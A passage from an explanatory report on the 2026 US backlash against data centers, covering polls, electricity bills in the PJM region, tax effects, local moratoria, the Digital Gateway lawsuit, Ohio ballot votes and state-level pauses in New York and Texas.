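| Ohio | Mostly | 55% | 27% | 67% |
| California | No | 47% | 24% | 66% |
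| South Dakota | No | 51% | 30% | 63% |

A University of Massachusetts Lowell poll also found 72% opposed in Maine, which is outside PJM. Differences in the polls' wording and method could easily hide a small PJM effect. Electricity prices have also risen outside PJM, and people there may blame data centers. But average electricity prices in Ohio were about 22% higher in February than a year earlier, more than twice the national increase, and opposition there doesn't stand out.

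Power bills alone also don't easily explain how much money people demand for their support. The median in the University of Virginia survey was $10,000, enough to cover $9 a month for more than 90 years. Among people with household incomes above $150,000, the median was $50,000.

The market monitor's May report can't have affected Gallup's 71% figure because it came out after the interviews, but earlier increases in bills could have contributed. The evidence suggests that bills are one cause of opposition among several. They may help explain why opposition grew quickly in 2025 and why politicians talk about it so much, but they don't seem to be the reason opponents are a majority.

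### The case for hosting one: jobs and taxes

Supporters see data centers as essential infrastructure that covers its own costs. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Pluribus News that the industry supports 5.5 million US jobs and contributed $204 billion in federal, state and local taxes in 2024. Supporters also argue that hospitals, banks and schools depend on data centers every day, that large customers with steady demand help utilities plan, and that developers pay for most of the equipment that connects them to the grid, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Understanding How Residents Truly Feel About Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026). An opinion article in the Washington Examiner describes a data center as "literally just a warehouse full of computers" and says that Loudoun County, Virginia, has the most data centers of any US county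 and is also the richest.

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's research agency, tested many of these claims. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors, and that about 1,500 people work on site at the peak of construction. JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, mostly through construction.

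A county that approves one building after another, as Loudoun has, can keep construction crews busy for years, but a rural county with a single project will lose most of the jobs when the building opens. Many people don't seem to expect this, since nearly two-thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents thought a data center would create long-term jobs.

The argument that data centers bring in tax revenue is much stronger, at least in some places. JLARC found that in five Virginia localities with established data centers, the industry provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue, with Loudoun County the highest. Loudoun's wealth is weaker evidence of the industry's benefits, because the county is a Washington suburb with many well-paid commuters.

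Loudoun earns so much because it can tax the computers as well as the building, and companies replace their computers every few years. Other communities may get far less. Kassir warns that a large announced investment may bring little lasting revenue where the equipment is exempt from tax or officials have granted an abatement. She argues that a community should compare a data center with whatever else could use the same land, water and grid connection, rather than with an empty lot.

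State governments often give up tax revenue to attract data centers. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, an exemption JLARC valued at $928 million in fiscal year 2023. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, cites more recent annual losses of $1.6 billion in Virginia, $2.5 billion in Georgia and $1 billion in Texas, according to NationofChange. Virginia's $1.6 billion loss is roughly $470 a year for each of its about 3.4 million households, several times what data centers add to the capacity charge in the 2 kW example.

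These estimates count the tax on every purchase, including those by companies that would have built elsewhere without the exemption. But Miklian cites research showing that governments have often paid companies to build where they had already decided to build. The true loss is therefore probably less than $1.6 billion but well above zero. Loudoun can benefit greatly while the state as a whole does less well, because the county collects property tax and the state gives up sales tax.

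Officials see the revenue in their budgets, while a resident might notice only a slightly lower tax rate. This difference helps explain why officials spoke more favorably than residents in the meetings that Rauh and his colleagues studied. Miklian argues that it also weakens developers' usual threat to build somewhere else. The threat works on officials who want the investment, but residents who expect no job from the project may be glad if it is built elsewhere.

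### Water, noise and backup generators

Water use is the objection people raise most readily, and its validity depends on the data center. JLARC found that most Virginia data centers use about as much water as a large office building or less, though a few use far more. Nationally, data centers used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014 (Gioino 2026, *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*). That would supply about 155,000 homes for a year at 300 gallons a day, which is typical for an American household. This is very little for the whole country, but a single large site can strain a small town's supply in a drought.

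How much water and electricity a data center uses depends largely on how it cools its computers. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water but saves electricity. Closed-loop systems reuse the same water and lose little of it, but they can need more power. A developer who chooses a closed-loop system in response to complaints about water may therefore add to electricity demand, which is why Koyama and her co-authors want companies to disclose both water and electricity use for each site.

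Noise affects fewer people but can be very unpleasant for them. Cooling fans run day and night, and JLARC found that the constant sound bothers some neighbors even though it is rarely loud enough to exceed local noise limits. Those limits often use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a data center can comply and still produce a hum that neighbors hear indoors. About a third of Virginia's data centers were near homes when JLARC studied them.

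Good measurements of data center noise are scarce. *Data Centers* (2026), a study that focuses on Brazil, criticizes earlier research in Ashburn, in Loudoun County, for relying on two readings, one of 28.0 decibels about 60 meters from a data center and one of 22.3 decibels in a neighborhood 3 kilometers away. Both readings are very quiet, but without a documented method they can't establish what neighbors usually hear or that the noise is harmless.

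Backup generators are usually a weaker reason to object. They burn diesel and can pollute the air nearby, but JLARC found in Virginia in 2024 that companies seldom run them and that existing rules largely limit the harm. That finding shouldn't reassure people who live near data centers that generate their own electricity, because those gas turbines may run all the time. Mahoney traces much of the current movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

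### Why refusing a data center does little for the bill

The Citizens Utility Board supports local control over where companies build data centers, but Sherman warns that a community can't protect its bills by blocking a project. Customers across PJM share most of the costs of a data center built anywhere in the region.

Many refusals together would lower demand and, in principle, the price. But the July 2026 price was capped and would otherwise have been far higher, so a modest fall in demand would not have changed what customers pay.

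PJM fell short of its reserve target by the equivalent of about 7,300 MW of peak demand. Counties would have to refuse about 73 data centers of 100 MW each to close that gap, assuming PJM had counted the full demand of each one in its forecast and the developers didn't build elsewhere in the region. The capacity price could start to fall somewhat earlier, since PJM pays less as reserves approach the target, but a handful of refusals would almost certainly leave it at the cap.

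Even stopping every data center would save a household only a modest amount while the cap lasts. The market monitor estimates that removing all of them from the 2028/29 forecast, including those already running, would cut the monthly capacity charge in the 2 kW example by about $7.40.

Refusals can help customers in other ways. Lower demand would reduce the shortfall and the risk of blackouts, even if the capacity price stayed the same. It could also lower energy prices, which the capacity cap doesn't cover, because PJM could run expensive plants less at busy times. PJM might also need fewer new transmission lines. If the cap expires after the next auction while supply is still short, each refusal would help customers more.

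Financial incentives would still discourage a county from rejecting a data center to lower electricity bills. The county would give up all of the local tax revenue, while about 67 million people would share any saving from a lower capacity price. Someone in New Jersey who is worried about bills therefore has a reason to care what Loudoun County approves, but can't vote there. Residents who object to noise or the loss of farmland can gain much more from local opposition, because their own county board can keep those problems out of their neighborhood by rejecting the project.

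## How do residents fight a project, and how often do they win?

Residents who get a data center question onto a local ballot almost always win. On November 3, 2026, they won at least 40 such votes across the country and lost one. But most projects never face a public vote, and companies cancel relatively few. Of 898 projects for which Miklian had both a county and an announcement month, companies had started building 43% by October 2026 and had cancelled 11%, while the rest were still planned. Some of the cancelled projects may have failed because of money or grid connection problems rather than local opposition.

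Before a vote, residents can fill the hearing room and press officials to refuse a rezoning or adopt a moratorium. Afterwards, they can sue, force a referendum or vote the officials out. In Prince William County, Virginia, opponents needed several of these methods to stop one enormous project.

### Hearings and rezonings

Residents have a good chance of stopping a project that needs a rezoning, because the officials who must approve it face reelection. A rezoning request can also make a secret plan public, as it did when Talen Energy applied to rezone farmland in Montour County, Pennsylvania.

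Where zoning already allows data centers, a project may be approved automatically, without a vote that residents could try to influence. Prince William County's supervisors voted unanimously in September 2026 to end these automatic approvals, Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

A large turnout doesn't guarantee that residents will win. In December 2023, the same county's supervisors heard more than 17 hours of public comment on the Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centers near Manassas National Battlefield Park. The planning commission and the board's own staff had recommended rejecting the plan, but the board approved it four to three, with one abstention, at the end of a 27-hour meeting.

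Courts may not help residents who feel ignored. Opponents sued over a 2022 change to Prince William County's long-range land-use plan, arguing that supervisors had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" what people told them at the hearing. The Court of Appeals of Virginia rejected that argument, according to its later opinion on the Digital Gateway, *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County v. Oak Valley Homeowners* (Raphael, 2026).

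Officials may listen more closely to residents after watching colleagues lose their seats. By July 2026, supporters of the Digital Gateway had lost their seats on Prince William County's board of supervisors. That month, the board unanimously refused to change the plan for Dulles South, a proposed data center development of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

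### Moratoria

Miklian counted 603 moratoria and other local restrictions on data centers in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026, 58 in 2025 and 11 in earlier years. A moratorium often lasts about six months. Most of the 603 restrictions were still in force, with 502 active and 46 extended. Officials had replaced 30 with other rules, rescinded six and let 19 expire.

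The exact total is uncertain because Moratorium Nation, the inventory it comes from, marks 234 of its 603 records for further checking. The systematic search for records ran only from May to July 2026, so the inventory may have missed some older moratoria that had already expired. But 2026 would still stand out unless it missed hundreds of them.

Ohio accounts for a large share of the moratoria. It had 125 in place before the November election, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026).

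Miklian found no recorded data center project in 256 (58%) of the 445 counties with a restriction, which suggests that most were not reacting to a project of their own. Still, local governments had adopted a restriction in 27% of the counties with a recorded project, compared with 10% of those without.

Acting early has a clear legal advantage, because no developer yet holds a permit under the old rules. It also makes success hard to measure, since a county's moratorium may not have stopped any project if no company had planned to build there.

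Counties that react to a project tend to act quickly. In a typical month, about one county in 1,000 adopted its first restriction. In the six months beginning with a project's announcement, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, or roughly 18 more counties per 1,000. In later months, it was less than half a percentage point higher. This could be because residents are angriest when the news breaks, or because officials know that a moratorium has little effect once permits are issued.

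Local news coverage seems to help residents organize, but Miklian's figures don't show that it leads to more restrictions. By the month a project was announced, residents had taken some recorded action in 22 of 95 counties where local news had covered it and 9 of 96 where it had not. Over the next five months, officials adopted restrictions in 11 of 82 counties with coverage and 10 of 82 without.

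Campaigners may also carry ideas from one county to the next. Iowa Public Radio reported in July 2026 that Linn County had paused new applications, and seven weeks later the city council in Waterloo, in another county, adopted its own pause. Miklian tested whether a county was more likely to act after a neighboring county with the same opposition group had acted. The estimate was positive, but it rested on only five cases and its confidence interval included zero.

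The records of which groups worked where are also unreliable. AI models checked 100 of these records against excerpts from their sources and found that the excerpts fully supported naming the group in only seven cases and partly supported it in ten.

A moratorium often comes too late to stop the project that prompted it, because officials may pause new applications while letting pending ones continue, as in Birmingham, Alabama. The city of Independence paused new data centers but exempted one that the AI computing company Nebius had already submitted for review.

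### A lawsuit over a newspaper ad

Opponents may be able to overturn a project's approval if the government failed to follow its own procedures. The Digital Gateway, for example, collapsed after a county clerk didn't confirm an order for a newspaper advertisement.

Virginia law required Prince William County to advertise the December 12, 2023, hearing at least twice, with at least six days between the first and second ads. The county's ordinance also required the second ad to appear at least five days before the hearing. The county planned to run ads in the Washington Post on November 28 and December 5. The clerk submitted the first ad, and the newspaper told her to confirm the order by 3 p.m. the next day. She didn't, and the ad never ran.

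The county then ran ads on December 2, 5 and 9. The first two were only three days apart, and the third ran three days before the hearing, so no two of them met both requirements. The ads also listed where residents could read the proposed ordinances, but those documents weren't available until December 7.

The day before the hearing, a lawyer for some landowners wrote to the supervisors, threatening to sue unless they postponed it. At the start of the meeting, Supervisor Robert Weir proposed waiting until the county had given proper notice. The board rejected his proposal, five to three.

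Opponents had 30 days to sue over the notice, and two groups did. Different judges heard the two cases and reached opposite conclusions about who was at fault. In October 2024, Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed one case, believing that the newspaper was at fault, which would have excused the county. In the other, Judge Kimberly Irving held a five-day trial and decided that the clerk was at fault. She voided all three of the project's rezonings in August 2025.

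The Court of Appeals upheld Irving's decision on March 31, 2026. It also ruled that people with standing (a sufficient personal stake in the outcome) could sue over defective advertising of a hearing even if they had known about the hearing and spoken at it. This makes the decision useful to opponents elsewhere in Virginia, who are likely to have attended the hearings they want to challenge.

The county and Compass Datacenters, one of the two developers, dropped their appeals in April. The other developer, QTS, continued alone until July 2, when it withdrew its appeal to the state supreme court and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

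The county could have advertised properly and approved the project again, but the board had changed. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which supported the opponents in court, said that a new board would not have approved it and that public opposition "was ultimately what killed the project itself" (All Virginia News, *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future*, 2026).

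Merritt is probably right about the second vote, but the lawsuit was essential too. Without it, the developers would have kept the rezonings that the old board had granted them, even if the new board opposed them. The opponents needed the election so that the board wouldn't restore the rezonings after the court canceled them.

The decision removed a very large potential electricity customer. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, another opponent, estimated that the Digital Gateway would have needed 3 to 6 GW. Cancelling the project doesn't reduce the 7.3 GW shortfall in PJM's July 2026 auction by that amount, though. PJM's forecast for 2028/29 may have included little or none of the project's demand, and the developers could build elsewhere in the region.

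Ann Wheeler, who chaired the Prince William County board when it approved the Digital Gateway, said the county expected about $65 million in data center revenue in its 2020 budget and about $550 million in its 2027 budget. The 2022 change to the county plan still stands. A developer could propose data centers in the same area again, but would need a new rezoning from a much less friendly board.

### Referendums and recalls in Ohio

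In some places, residents can put an issue to a public vote. They can use a referendum to try to overturn something the council has approved, or an initiative to propose a rule of their own. Organizers usually have to collect signatures from a set number of voters, which may be only a few hundred in a small town.

In Wilmington, Ohio, residents petitioned for a referendum on the rezoning for a $6 billion data center. The city had rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial so that a developer could build it. To challenge the decision, a residents' group needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the number of people who voted in the last election for governor. It submitted 1,529 in March 2026, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a page on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections.

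In November, roughly 80% of voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected all four rezonings, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The developer can't use those parcels for the data center without a new decision from the city, but could still ask for one or look for land elsewhere.

Meta plans a $1 billion data center in Piqua that could draw up to 1.4 GW, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The city commission approved a Meta data center in November 2025. A year later, voters banned data centers from the city by about two to one and removed three commissioners who had supported the project, including the mayor and vice-mayor.

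Piqua's officials lost their jobs, but Meta may still keep its data center. The ban came a year after the approval and may not affect permits that officials had already issued. A recall also does not necessarily reverse the decisions officials made before it.

About 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, supported a data center ban, and organizers hope it will keep out an 18-building data center for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's computing business. But Rogelberg reports that the ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby.

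Whether a ban stops a project can depend as much on city limits as on timing. Upper Sandusky approved a ban after Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas plant to supply a data center on the next lot. Angela Huffman, who farms about 10 miles away, described the site as right outside the city. If the site stays outside the city limits, a rule that applies only within them won't cover it.

The threat of losing office may influence decisions in more places than any ban does. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that candidates in several states have publicly blamed election losses on their support for disputed projects. They may be wrong about why they lost, and losing candidates have reasons to blame a single unpopular issue. But other officials who hear that explanation may still decide that a yes vote is too risky.

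### The ballot votes of November 3, 2026

The first ballot measure related to data centers passed on April 7, 2026, seven months before the midterms. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters supported requiring public approval for special tax districts worth more than $10 million, which cities can use to help finance data centers (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026). By November 13, voters had decided 47 such measures, and 46 of the results limited development, according to Ballotpedia's count in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). The article also lists four more votes scheduled for December in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

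Most of those votes took place on November 3. Miklian counted 42 questions that day in 39 communities and eight states, and the side favoring restriction won all of them. Its share of the vote ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%. News reports based on Ballotpedia's list said opponents had won 40 of 41 measures in ten states.

The best-known case on which the counts differ is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Voters there rejected a proposal to require independent reviews, public hearings and written findings before the city approved large developments. The vote was 325 to 105. The proposal also applied to other industries, which is probably why Miklian left it out of his list of questions specifically about data centers.

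Harwood's result was also a weak endorsement of data centers. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the measure would not have affected the large data center Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because he thought its requirements would be too expensive for such a small city.

Without Harwood, Ballotpedia's list would have 40 measures in nine states, which still doesn't match Miklian's 42 in eight. Fortune counted 45, including Harwood, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The compilers had to judge which questions to count. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes rules requiring voter approval for development if residents wrote them to stop a data center. None of these choices changes the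 overall result.

Voters opposed data centers whether that required a yes or a no vote. In Miklian's count, they approved all 29 questions that proposed restrictions and rejected all 13 that would have allowed or endorsed development. However, ten of the 42 votes were advisory, so officials can legally ignore them. Mahoney therefore goes too far in describing every result outside Harwood as either banning data centers or halting planned ones.

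Ohio held about half of the votes, with 21 questions in 18 communities. Opponents of data centers won all of them. The table follows Rogelberg's descriptions of the questions.

| What voters decided | Where | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bans or tight limits on data centers | Piqua, Trenton, Upper Sandusky, Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon, Sunbury, Grove City, Monroeville and Pataskala | 13 |
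| Whether to keep rezonings for a data center | Wilmington | 4 |
| Zoning restrictions to protect farmland | Monroe and Sprigg townships | 2 |
| Whether to block a campus already under construction | Ashville | 1 |
| Noise limits and financial guarantees before a developer gets local tax breaks | Perry | 1 |

Many of the Ohio bans apply only to large data centers. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, for example, banned those using more than 25 MW (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). That limit would allow a traditional data center but keep out the largest AI sites. Nine communities modeled their measures on a statewide amendment proposed by the campaign group Conserve Ohio. The group also helped many local leaders draft the wording (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*).

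More than 87% of voters in Perry supported making developers that want tax breaks take out a bond, which works somewhat like an insurance policy, to back their promises of local revenue. It was one of the most popular measures in the state. Unlike a ban, it doesn't keep data centers out, though a village that wanted no data center might also have voted for it.

The vote's immediate effect in Ashville is uncertain. Rogelberg says residents voted to entirely block a campus under construction, but Miklian says the vote was on a resolution about development negotiations. Rejecting a resolution may not force the builders to leave.

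Illinois had seven measures, all of which also went against data centers, and New Jersey had at least one. At least 29 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures were in states that lie wholly or partly in PJM. This doesn't show that PJM's prices caused the measures, because Ohio's campaigners had a template and legal help, and residents of many other states can't easily put such questions on the ballot.

These results also show opposition in Republican-voting communities, which casts doubt on the idea that it comes mainly from Democrats. Of the 38 communities that Miklian matched to their 2024 presidential vote, 29 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Donald Trump had won 77.0% of the votes cast for the two main parties, and 79.7% of voters chose the restrictive side in November 2026. In Granville, where Kamala Harris had won 64.7%, the restrictive side got 82.4%.

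The communities that voted were not a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures began with citizens' initiatives, according to Mahoney, and people are more likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. But the median of 77.2% is close to the 76% of voters nationwide who told exit pollsters they would oppose a data center in their community, so opinion in the places that held votes may be fairly typical.

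### Do early restrictions stop construction?

Ballot results show what voters want, but not what happens to projects. Miklian's study is the most detailed attempt to measure those outcomes. He combined four public sources into a list of 2,191 data center projects and matched them by county to the 603 local restrictions. His main comparison uses the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month.

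For 110 projects, a government somewhere in the project's county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months. The table compares those projects with the other 788. The figures for cancelled and unbuilt projects in the last column are calculated from his totals.

| Status in October 2026 | Early restriction in the county | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Construction started | 18 (16%) | 370 (47%) |
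| Announced, not started | 68 (62%) | 347 (44%) |
| Cancelled | 24 (22%) | 71 (9%) |

Most of the 31-point gap in construction disappears when Miklian compares projects announced in the same month and accounts for their reported size. In this comparison, projects with an early restriction were 7.9 percentage points less likely to have started construction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.8 points less likely to 2.0 points more likely, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

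Timing explains much of the original gap. Companies announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to reach construction, much less time than a data center announced in 2024. Only 15 of the 487 projects that Miklian could follow for a full year had an early restriction, too few for a reliable comparison.

The higher cancellation rate is also limited evidence that restrictions stop projects, because ten of the 24 cancelled projects in restricted counties ended before officials adopted the restriction. Another six ended in the same month, and only eight, or 7% of the 110 projects, clearly ended afterwards. Opposition could still have caused some of the earlier cancellations, since a developer might quit when it sees a moratorium coming.

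Miklian's method can also count a project as restricted when the restriction doesn't apply to it. The Nebius project in Independence is in the restricted group even though the city exempted it. Leaving it out increases the estimated gap slightly, to 8.8 points, but the interval still includes zero.

A larger problem is that Miklian matched projects and restrictions by county, although most of the restrictions came from smaller governments. Of the 175 pairs he identified, 39 involved a restriction by a county government, 80 by a city and 31 by a township. A city's moratorium doesn't stop a data center in a township 20 miles away, but the two could be paired if they were in the same county.

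This mismatch could hide a real effect by including many projects that no restriction covered. It could also produce a false effect if counties with many worried towns differ in other ways from counties without them. Settling the matter would require checking each ordinance against each site's location and application date.

Miklian predicted that restrictions would be most effective where residents had organized first, but one of his results contradicts this. Developers had started 17 of 71 projects in counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, but only one of 39 in counties without it. After adjustment, the gap relative to other projects was 1.4 points in counties with earlier opposition and 20.2 points in those without.

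Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something specific to fight, but may also put the project beyond the reach of a moratorium on new applications. That fits what happened in Birmingham. Residents may also notice advanced projects more often than speculative ones. Organized opposition would then be associated with more construction even if it slowed every project somewhat.

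The opposition records are too patchy to choose between these explanations or to show that organizing backfires. The four sources Miklian used cover some places much better than others, and missing one active group in a county misclassifies that county's projects.

Miklian concludes, with qualifications, that residents can stop data centers and that they do best when they act early. The Digital Gateway and Wilmington cases show that residents can sometimes stop a project even after officials have approved it. His national figures are better evidence of when governments adopt restrictions than of whether restrictions stop construction. A follow-up in 2027 or 2028 could be much more informative, because most of the 68 unbuilt projects in restricted counties should have started construction or been abandoned by then.

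### What counts as blocked or delayed?

Publicized totals of "blocked and delayed" projects can make opponents look more successful than a count of cancellations would. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, sells reports with such figures and invites readers to "stay ahead of growing political risks for data centers". Because its customers want to know about opposition, it has a reason to find as much as possible. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but a combined total doesn't show how many projects were cancelled.

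Miklian separates delay, in which a project takes longer to reach some stage of development, from permanent prevention, in which the developer abandons it. A delayed project can later be abandoned. The Digital Gateway was delayed when Judge Irving voided its rezonings in August 2025, and it counted as permanently blocked only when QTS gave up 11 months later. The project might have continued if the appeal had succeeded.

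Even a delay can help opponents, because it gives them time to elect a new board and costs the developer money while other sites become available. But totals that combine delayed and abandoned projects count a six-month pause the same as an abandoned campus, and a few huge proposals that might never have found enough money or electricity can make up most of a total in dollars.

A tracker should also have some evidence, such as a refused rezoning or a statement from the company, before it credits opposition with stopping a project. A developer that can't get a grid connection may quit a county where residents have been protesting, and a tracker could still reasonably list that project as one that faced opposition.

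## What have state and federal politicians done about the backlash?

Many state politicians who courted data centers a few years ago now promise to restrain them, but few have stopped one. New York has paused state permits for large new data centers for up to a year. Texas announced two pauses, and its governor ended one ten days after losing reelection. The U.S. Senate twice blocked a bill on power costs in September 2026. Federal law gives no agency a general power to overrule a county that refuses to rezone private land for a data center.

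### Conditions, tax breaks and overrides in the PJM states

Governors in the PJM states have mostly tried to set terms for data centers rather than keep them out. In his February 2026 budget address, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro proposed standards for developers who want the state's help with permits and tax credits. Among other conditions, these developers would have to bring or pay for their own power and be open with the community about their plans. The standards would have less influence on developers who don't need that help.

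Pennsylvania's towns have limited power to refuse a data center. State courts expect a municipality's zoning to allow every lawful use of land somewhere within its borders. In 2001, the state Supreme Court ruled in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* that Pennsylvania's planning law doesn't let towns impose moratoria on development. A Pennsylvania township that copied one of Ohio's bans would therefore risk losing in court.

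West Virginia has gone further than its neighbors in overriding local governments. Its 2025 law stops counties and towns from limiting data centers and gives the host county only 30% of the property tax from the projects it covers, so the county also loses most of the revenue that might have persuaded it to agree.

Maryland removed a state obstacle to building data centers. In 2023, a developer abandoned plans for a large data center in Frederick County after the utility commission declined to exempt all 168 of the project's diesel backup generators from a full review. The next year, Governor Wes Moore signed a law that exempts such generators from that review.

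In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of very large data centers to study the noise at nearby homes and schools before local officials voted on a project. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it as unnecessary red tape, although it would have left the decision with the county.

Tax exemptions are states' most direct tool, because legislatures can change them without touching local zoning. States have found them easier to grant than to withdraw. Virginia passed a law in 2023 that lets the biggest investors keep their sales tax exemption until as late as 2050. New Jersey set aside up to $500 million in tax credits for AI businesses and data centers in 2024. Ohio's legislature voted to end the state's data center exemption in the 2025 budget, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal. In February 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker proposed suspending new data center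 tax breaks for two years, but companies that already had them would have kept them.

### Power bills in the 2025 and 2026 elections

Electricity prices became a major issue in New Jersey's 2025 race for governor. Bills had risen 17% to 20% that June, and Democrat Mikie Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency on utility costs and freeze rates. Her Republican opponent, Jack Ciattarelli, blamed the energy policies of the Democrats who ran the state. Sherrill won by about 14 points. The campaign debate was mostly about bills, and data centers were one of several explanations for them.

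Data centers themselves were a bigger campaign issue in Virginia. Democrat Abigail Spanberger, who wanted them to pay more of the cost of their power, won the governorship by 15 points. John McAuliff, a Democrat who built much of his campaign around data centers, unseated a Republican state delegate in a district that includes part of Loudoun County. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that November, so it is hard to say how many votes either issue changed.

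A year later the issue had spread well beyond PJM. Democrats Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree won the governorships of Georgia and Maine after calling for statewide pauses on data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which data centers' effect on bills had become contentious. In Michigan, a small part of which is in PJM, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed linked data centers to the cost of living and supported a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township.

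Companies that want more data centers spent heavily to counter the backlash. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars through a network of groups. One of its affiliates, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio, where data centers were an issue in the Senate race between Sherrod Brown and Jon Husted. Ruddock, who is sympathetic to opponents of data centers, judges that the industry's spending achieved little.

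In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). That figure probably overstates the role of data centers, because the question combined them with AI and voters can call an issue crucial but still vote for their usual party. Ruddock also cautions that statewide races rarely turn on one issue.

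The biggest upset was in Texas, but the state is a poor test of whether opposing data centers wins elections, because both candidates for governor were campaigning against data centers by November.

### What the statewide pauses cover

| Measure | What it pauses | What it leaves out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, July 14 | State environmental permits for new data centers of about 50 MW or more | Smaller and existing data centers | Can last until July 2027 |
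| Maine's bill | Large new data centers | No exception for a project planned in a former mill town | Vetoed, but the incoming governor favors a pause |
| Texas, August 3 | New data center connections to the state's main grid, until an audit is complete | Operating data centers, areas on other grids, and projects with their own power | Audit findings due December 10 |
| Texas, September 21 | State environmental permits for data center projects | Permits issued before the order | Over, with permits moving again by November 16 |

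The clearest example is New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers while regulators write rules on their energy and water use. She also plans to ask the legislature to repeal sales tax exemptions for massive data centers, according to her announcement (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). During the pause, the state will hold a proceeding to make data centers pay more for their energy or supply their own (Brown, 2026, *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*).

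The order may not cover every project. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that supports the pause, says the order covers discretionary permits, which officials can choose to refuse, and wants the state to make sure developers find no loopholes. The group also urged Hochul to sign a broader moratorium that the legislature had passed in June, but her office considered that bill complex and in need of more work.

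New York also had less to lose from the pause than Virginia would have. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) notes that New York had not attracted the very largest data centers. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, objected that local governments should be free to make deals with technology companies if a project promises enough economic benefit.

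Maine's governor, Janet Mills, acted on a similar concern earlier in 2026 when she vetoed a moratorium because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. She objected only to that effect of the bill, so a new version with an exception for the town might have a better chance, especially under Pingree.

### What did Texas actually pause?

Texas Governor Greg Abbott gave two separate orders, and neither stopped data center construction across the state. Some accounts describe the pause as a halt on all data centers, others as a paperwork exercise.

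Abbott had been one of the industry's strongest supporters. In 2015 he signed a law giving large data centers tax breaks for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026, while campaigning in rural areas where projects had angered residents, he wanted to end the tax break and ban AI data centers from rural neighborhoods.

The Texas governor's first order, on August 3, told ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, to audit data centers before approving any more connections. Developers had to report their power and water use, tax breaks, owners and plans to limit harm to neighbors. ERCOT was then reviewing about 474 GW of connection requests, more than five times the highest demand it had ever served, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. About 90% of the requests came from data centers.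 Many of those projects will never be built, since developers often apply in several places for a single data center.

The number of projects affected depends on which part of the process is meant:

- More than 1,800 projects were waiting for a connection.
- About 250 to 300 of them, with 200 GW of demand, were in the first group ERCOT planned to study together, and only these faced the main audit. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that ERCOT had already planned to check projects in this group, so the order mostly moved the checks forward and added requirements.
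- ERCOT asked 465 projects about their effects on nearby communities. The law firm Pillsbury explains that this request generally covered data centers of 25 MW or more that had not yet started up, while the main audit began at 75 MW.

On August 20, the utility commission let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit. Pillsbury told its clients that regulators "have not halted data center development" and that well-funded projects might benefit if the audit cleared speculative ones out of the queue. But final approvals were paused. ERCOT expected to approve no large data centers until after the midterms, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

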